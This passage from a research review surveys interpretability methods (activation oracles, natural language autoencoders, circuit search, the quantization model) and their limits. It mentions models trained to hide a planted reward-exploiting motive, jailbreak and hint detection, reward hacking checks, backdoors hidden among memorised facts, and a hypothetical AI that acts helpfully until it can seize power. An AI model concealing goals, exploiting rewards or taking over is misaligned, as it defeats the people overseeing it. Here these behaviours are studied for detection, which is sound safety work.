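Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, used description scores to track the training of a two-part system. An encoder reads activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reduces each token's activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives only these concepts and a question about the model, which it answers in words. The researchers first trained both parts on web text, where the encoder reads the activations for 16 tokens and the decoder predicts the next 16. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

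The decoder's predictions improved steadily with training. The concepts' description scores also rose with more data but began to level off around 100 million tokens. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions levelled off too, so the training objective may be responsible. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active features eventually overtook the new system.

Some abilities appeared suddenly. With 16 concepts, the system could hardly detect when Llama was using a secret hint until training reached 72 million tokens. The same happened with one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions. A developer who had stopped at 36 million tokens would have had little reason to expect either ability.

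The list of concepts can also help check the decoder's answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But the same description mentions full stops and future events, so a fair test would need to show that the concept is less active on harmless requests. The decoder's answer has better support in another case, where Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder sometimes reported that Llama was thinking about times and dates, and earlier researchers had corrected this mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

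An activation oracle does not use the list of concepts. It is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question. At each placeholder token in its prompt, the oracle rescales the activation under study, v, to the length of its own activation, h, and adds the two, giving h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖. It then continues from the result. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the prediction of nearby words. For Qwen3-8B, training took about ten hours on one H100.

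They tested the oracles on planted secrets, including models trained to hint at a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, accuracy was highest with all three kinds of training example. At 400,000 examples, mixing all three kinds beat mixing two on most tests, and using a million examples improved results further. The gains were uneven. On facts about invented people, accuracy in open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, with no clear difference between training mixtures.

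Better training examples can help even when the amount of training stays the same. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) kept training at 50 million tokens and raised the score on its benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest gain came from adding training questions about what a model would go on to write in its reasoning. The answers became less vague, but the researchers called the gains in capability marginal.

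An oracle's correct answer may come only from nearby text that it has reconstructed from the activations, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this, and reports that answers are often too vague to be wrong. Tests that ask for a secret word largely avoid text inversion because the word never appears in the text. But an oracle may fail to name a word that the activations do contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

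Effort can also go into asking the same question repeatedly. In a secret-word test, the oracle Bauer and colleagues used was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only words that at least eight of ten answers agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but it left answers for only 19.4% of cases and discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence when oracles answered freely. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal, and one oracle's ratings were higher, on average, when it was wrong.

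### Turning text back into what it describes

Another way to test a description is to have a reader reconstruct the thing it describes. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) applies this test to a simple case, mathematical formulas rather than language models. A program had fitted the formulas to data, and Llama 3 8B described each one in words. A second copy of Llama read only the description and wrote down a formula. The description passed if the two formulas gave nearly the same results on 200 inputs. Otherwise, the first copy wrote a more detailed one.

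| Most detailed level tried | Share of 250 runs that had passed |
|---|---|
| Overall trend | 4% |
| Each term and its direction | 57% |
| Relative size of the effects | 70% |
| Nonlinear effects and interactions | 80% |
| Full term-by-term account | 84% |

The returns diminish, and part of the rise comes from having more attempts. On four of the five datasets, the detail needed varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different fitted formulas, so a run that failed at one level could pass at the next by luck. A list of terms and directions also doesn't determine a formula's coefficients, so many explanations that passed at the second level presumably included numbers the instructions hadn't asked for.

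The second copy of Llama had no training for this task, so it had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make the same round trip with activations, but researchers train both ends together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a verbaliser that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Both parts start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, which helps keep the text readable.

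Variance explained started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on sixteen H100s.

On five tests with known answers, the explanations became more informative during training, although some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same, and the writing got worse.

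### False claims that help reconstruction

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes it correctly. Suppose a verbaliser mentions a particular king whenever a passage is about Korean history. The reconstructor can learn that the king signals Korean history, and the pair will score well even if no king appears in the passage. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at reading properties of the same activations.

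The explanations don't seem to contain a secret code, since reconstruction got only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them or translated them into French. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so training should favour the truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the topic hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones, as the example of the king suggests.

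Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as training progressed. They combined the share of claims that the source text didn't support and the number of writing defects into one index, which had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with variance explained in the three models. A rise in variance explained is therefore no evidence that false claims are becoming less common. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims, however, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

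The explanations also contained more true information. Lek and colleagues had another language model answer questions using either the right explanation or one for a closely related text with a different answer. At the start of training, the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other explanation did, on a geometric average. A few hundred updates later, the correct answer was three to eleven times as probable. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model, for example if it expects a word that the text doesn't contain.

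Changing the score may weaken the link between reconstruction and false claims. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly narrows this to left or right earns no extra reward, because the two directions average to zero and so don't improve the reconstructor's best single guess. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trained it to remove the noise, a task where ruling out up and down helps. The new method kept substantial gains in information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects.

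In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B to see which abilities improved along with the score.

| Measure | First 100 training steps | Up to step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction reward | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Naming planted secret words and injected concepts | Rises | Rises for most of the period |
| Naming a technique for a maths problem | Rises | Falls |
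| Identifying when a book was written | Rises | Falls |
| Estimating a blogger's age | Rises | No further gain |
| Telling whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Rises | No further gain |

The two falling measures fit the central worry. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may push out details useful to an auditor. The measures that stopped improving may instead have stopped because the activations contain little information about a blogger's age or about what the model would have answered without a hint. The first two tests might benefit from more of the same training.

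Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims directly, using a language model to check them against the text. Doing this for the last 50 steps of training made claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere apart from lower sensitivity to injected concepts. When they did it throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which can avoid false claims without telling a reader anything more.

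### Planted goals and new situations

An AI agent can also run a whole investigation, forming hypotheses and testing them with interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional research paper on the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide this. Agents with an NLA could discover the motive without access to the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help.

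The NLA started as a copy of the model that learned from the invented documents, but its own training data didn't include them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that agents found. Mentions of the planted motive generally became more common as the NLA trained, but they spiked about halfway through for reasons the researchers don't understand. An NLA for a later layer didn't mention the motive, so more training at the wrong layer might not have revealed it.

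A true explanation should also help people predict what a model will do in new situations. In 2023, Mills and colleagues showed GPT-4 examples of a model's answers, with or without explanations, and had it predict the model's answers to new questions. Averaged over twelve topics, none of the four kinds of explanation improved GPT-4's predictions. Activation readers may not have solved this problem. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several such methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

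### Learning to search for circuits

Circuits allow a different check, because people have already identified the components behind some behaviours by hand. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to search for circuits in GPT-2 Small. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. The agent then removes edges in batches, or all the edges leaving one component, until it chooses to stop. After each cut, one forward pass (a single run of the model) measures faithfulness. The reward favours small circuits but falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

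Khadka trained the agent on variants of three tasks and tested it on seven other behaviours. He compared the agent with ACDC, an older method that tests edges one by one, and with a selection based on EAP-IG scores alone. The circuits below all have a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (passes) | EAP-IG: edges | Agent: edges (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
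| Choosing a later year | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun (new) | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple logical deduction (new) | 108 (7,682) | Target not reached | 290 (2,446) |

ACDC needed about 8,300 passes per behaviour on average, compared with about 2,500 for the agent. But training the agent took around 600,000 passes, so it would have to find circuits for about 100 behaviours before it used fewer passes overall than ACDC. For the new behaviours, the table also leaves out roughly 40,000 passes of extra training per behaviour, several times as many as ACDC's entire search needed. Without this training, at least four of the seven new circuits had a faithfulness below 0.9. The benefit was largest for logical deduction, where the extra training raised faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.92 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290. Most of the other circuits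 shrank much less.

Khadka also checked for reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward without finding the real mechanism. Removing the circuits from the full model destroyed the behaviours, and random circuits of the same size had almost no faithfulness. For six of the new behaviours, the agent's circuits together contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with hundreds of edges can include many of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. On eight of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, ACDC reached the same target with less than half as many edges as the agent.

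The search improved on the ranking it started from. On nine of the ten behaviours, the agent's circuit was at least as faithful as one made from the same number of top-ranked edges. But the agent is rewarded partly for faithfulness, so this result doesn't show whether the search also brought the circuits closer to the real mechanism. One could test that by comparing how many of the hand-identified components the two equal-sized circuits for each behaviour contain.

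## Why the last part of a behaviour costs the most

Even a perfect search would have diminishing returns if a model uses a few mechanisms constantly and many others rarely. An analyst who started with the common ones would explain most of the behaviour quickly, but would then need more and more mechanisms for each further gain.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of this kind to explain why a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a single fact or an algorithm for adding numbers. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If this is right, they write,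 understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". They add that people could perhaps translate the quanta into something like code and run it in place of the network.

Suppose that predicting a random token requires the quantum of rank i with probability

pᵢ = i^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a)

where a is a positive constant and ζ(1+a) is the sum of i^−(1+a) over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, g, whenever the model uses it. If an explanation covers the first n quanta and omits the rest, the loss it fails to account for is g times the sum of pᵢ over all ranks above n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

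unexplained loss ≈ g × n^−a / (a × ζ(1+a))

The unexplained part therefore falls as n^−a. If a is 0.5, reducing the unexplained part tenfold takes 100 times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia language models. With that exponent, halving the unexplained part takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

| Quanta explained | Unexplained if a = 0.5 | Unexplained if a = 0.083 |
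|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 92% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 30% |

The table assumes infinitely many quanta, but a real model has learned only some of them, so its curve eventually reaches zero. In a model with a million quanta and an exponent of 0.083, the 100 most common account for half of what the model has learned, about 83,000 account for 90%, and about 760,000 account for 99%, leaving about 240,000 for the last 1%.

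The theory also implies that, if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with a tenth of the parameters has the most common tenth of the quanta. An explanation that covers this tenth would predict text about as well as the smaller model.

These figures are counts of mechanisms, so they measure effort only if every mechanism takes the same effort to explain. Rare mechanisms may take more, because an analyst has to read more text to find examples of them. The amount of text needed to find a fixed number of uses of the quantum of rank i is proportional to i^(1+a). If a is 0.5, a quantum 100 times further down the list requires 1,000 times as much text. Curved features could also slow the gains, but the long tail alone is enough to produce diminishing returns.

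### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input specified a subtask and contained 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits added up to an odd or even number. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the theory can work when the data has the right structure, but the researchers designed this data to have it.

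The evidence from language models is weaker. The exponent of 0.083 comes from six Pythia models, and the team left out a seventh, the largest, because it didn't fit the trend. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, as it should if the prediction depends on one quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume that learning is gradual.

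If most predictions depend on several quanta, the last part of a behaviour becomes even harder to explain. Suppose an explanation covers 95% of the uses of quanta, and a typical prediction relies on ten. If the gaps are independent, the explanation fully covers only about 60% of predictions (0.95¹⁰).

The team also tried to find the quanta of the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens with similar results, reasoning that predictions that depend on the same weights probably use the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08.

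Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But the prospects for interpretability vary greatly within that range. A slope of −1.24 means that a is 0.24, so halving the unexplained part takes 18 times as many quanta, rather than 4,200 times as many. The groups also contain only tokens with almost no loss, while most of the average loss comes from tokens the models predict badly.

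### Later tests

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) provides the most direct support since then. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 subtasks like those above. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median subtask, so the smooth curve was again an average of sudden steps. The network generally learned more frequent subtasks earlier (the rank correlation between frequency and time of learning was −0.80). They also extracted candidate quanta from a small transformer that writes out numbers in English, and used them to build a more readable model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour.

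In their theory, a quantum's difficulty also depends on what the network already knows, and the time needed to learn it is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. In one experiment, some tasks could build on the answers to simpler ones. When the harder tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the harder ones first, apparently through direct shortcuts. The same behaviour may therefore come from a few shared mechanisms or many separate ones, depending on the training data. A network with many separate mechanisms would take much longer to explain.

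Other work suggests that networks may not learn each quantum all at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the long tail, but its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful internal features built up gradually before a network suddenly mastered a task. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. These findings are problems for the quantization model's account of learning, but they matter less for the effort needed to explain a finished network, which depends on how many mechanisms the network has and how often it uses them.

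A more serious problem is that a power law in the loss may not come from a tail of mechanisms at all. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains it by how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart shrinks roughly as n^(−β). Random noise in the measured correlations shrinks as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of training tokens, so a model can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty that more context could remove after n tokens of context shrinks as n^(−γ), the excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

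Both β and γ can be estimated without counting skills. The predicted exponents closely matched the results of training small models on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which found power laws even with artificial data that has no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. These results don't rule out a long tail, since using distant context could itself require many rare mechanisms, but they do mean that the slope of a model's loss curve isn't enough to work out how many mechanisms the model has.

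The tail is hard to measure directly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law when AlphaZero, a game-playing system, plays Connect Four and Pentago. This is only indirect evidence about the tail, because a single mechanism may handle many positions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta researchers find in language models often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

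### Arithmetic by many rules or by one

Arithmetic shows what a large collection of mechanisms can look like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied in detail how four open language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The researchers measured an average faithfulness of 0.96 for this circuit when they set everything outside it to its average value over arithmetic prompts.

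Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough for high faithfulness on any one operation. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to one of the inputs being in a certain range. No single rule gives the answer 158, but many rules each raise its score a little.

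The team sorted 91% of these neurons into types of rule, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the rules explain. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and the prompts the rule covers was above 0.6. The types do predict what happens when neurons are removed. Knocking out all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other prompts. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't collapse.

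The explanation is much less informative about the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to apply to the problems the model got wrong, but slightly more did. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on these problems. Someone who knows the types of rule therefore understands how the model usually gets sums right, but would have to measure many neurons precisely to predict which sums it gets wrong. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, so covering all four operations takes between 7,500 and 9,300 neurons.

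Small networks trained only on modular addition are very different. They keep only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number m, and they can do this by adding angles on a circle, as in the earlier example with the last two digits of a sum. Each number x sits at the angle 2πkx/m, for some whole number k, and the network can add two angles with the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

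and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(x + y − c)/m), which is greatest when c is the right remainder. Using several values of k makes the right answer stand out more clearly from the others. One rule covers every pair of inputs, so the effort-fidelity curve has a single large jump instead of a long tail.

Nobody knows which case is more typical of large models. The small networks were trained on a single task, whereas Llama learned arithmetic from text along with everything else. Llama also treats each number up to 1,000 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. They found support for the idea that a skill can consist of many small mechanisms, but didn't test whether the rules' frequencies follow a power law.

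The length of the list may also depend on how the researchers divided up the model. They chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories. Earlier researchers had found that language models fine-tuned on arithmetic use periodic features, which repeat like positions on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues consider this only part of the mechanism, but a better description could still merge many of their rules. For example, an image generator might draw thousands of animals using fifty variables such as size and furriness. An analyst who looked for a separate feature for each animal would find a long tail of features that the generator doesn't have.

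### Memorised facts as a class

An analyst may not need to explain each item in the tail separately. Suppose a model can name the capitals of 200 countries. In the quantization model, each capital could be a separate quantum. But if the same attention heads and MLPs retrieve all of them, an analyst can explain the retrieval once and list the capitals in a table, which a computer could fill in by querying the model about each country. The explanation would still be long, but the analyst's work would hardly grow with the number of entries.

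How much the summary's lost fidelity matters depends on how the summary is used. From "The model retrieves the capital it has memorised", we can predict that the answer to a question about Australia will be a city, but not whether it will be Canberra or Sydney. Without the table of capitals, the summary would therefore be a poor replacement for the model. But it may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the model reasons about the question or looks up the answer. What remains unexplained is then mostly a list of facts, and adding more of them to the summary wouldn't teach the analyst much about how the model works.

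But this is safe only if the remainder consists of harmless facts. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, can also be a memorised association. A random check of the tail gives only limited reassurance. If an analyst examines 300 randomly chosen associations and finds nothing unusual, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are unusual, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In a tail of a million associations, nearly 10,000 could still be unusual.

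A stronger argument would show that the retrieval mechanism can only supply facts, whatever is in the table. For example, the analyst might show that the mechanism's output affects which city the model names but can't affect whether the model follows its instructions. The argument would have to cover every possible entry, but the analyst wouldn't have to read them all.

### Rare behaviours that matter most

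AI safety researcher Vojta Kovarik argues that explaining a high share of a model's loss can't guarantee that the model is safe. He imagines a superintelligent system that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for 100% of the loss on ordinary inputs, but using the system would still be fatal. Since nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter, Kovarik concludes that an explanation would have to account for 100% of the loss on all possible inputs. He makes an exception for running the explanation in place of the system, which would remove the dangerous behaviour.

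In the discussion that followed, the reply was that interpretability researchers want to explain a system's internal workings as well as its outputs, so a good account of the imagined system would include the part that checks whether it can take over. Explaining a high share of the loss in terms people understand would be impressive, at least for tasks where nobody already knows an algorithm that works. If people already know one, they could use it to match the model's outputs without understanding the model, so they would need a test such as causal scrubbing to check that the model works the same way as their algorithm.

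The reply also said that someone who explained 99.9% of the loss on the training data, and confirmed the explanation with such a test, would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the model. In typical accounts of deception, a model reasons about whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, so the explanation would have to include the machinery for this. But the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. The danger could also come from something other than ordinary training, such as a backdoor someone had inserted. Kovarik agreed that the score is useful for tracking research progress. He had originally claimed that it isn't a good metric, but now claimed only that it isn't enough for guarantees.

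The remaining disagreement is largely about how the dangerous behaviour is built. Kovarik assumes that it can stay hidden on every input researchers test, while the reply is based on the assumption that it relies on machinery the model also uses for ordinary work. Even a mechanism that runs often may rarely affect the loss. Suppose part of the model checks every input for a chance to take over and never finds one. Swapping its activations between ordinary inputs would change nothing, so a hypothesis in which this part is irrelevant could get a perfect score on causal scrubbing. The explanation would expose the danger only if the same part, or the planning that depends on it, also helped the model predict text.

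The quantization model illustrates how much can remain in the unexplained 0.1%. If a is 0.5 and the analyst works in order of frequency, explaining 99.9% takes about 590,000 quanta. Each remaining quantum then affects fewer than one token in a billion. A service with a million users who each exchange 10,000 tokens a day would still use the most common of these quanta several times a day. The dangerous behaviour might also depend on circumstances that never occur in the training data, in which case an analyst working in order of frequency would never reach it.

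An analyst can instead start with the mechanisms that could do the most harm, or estimate the chance of a rare event from the weights. Another proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to leave the tail unexplained but raise an alarm whenever the model's behaviour depends on it. This would still need very high coverage. If the explained mechanisms cover 99.9% of tokens and the gaps are spread at random, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one token that sets off the alarm. Covering 99.99% would reduce this to about 5%, but would take 100 times as many explained mechanisms if the exponent is 0.5.
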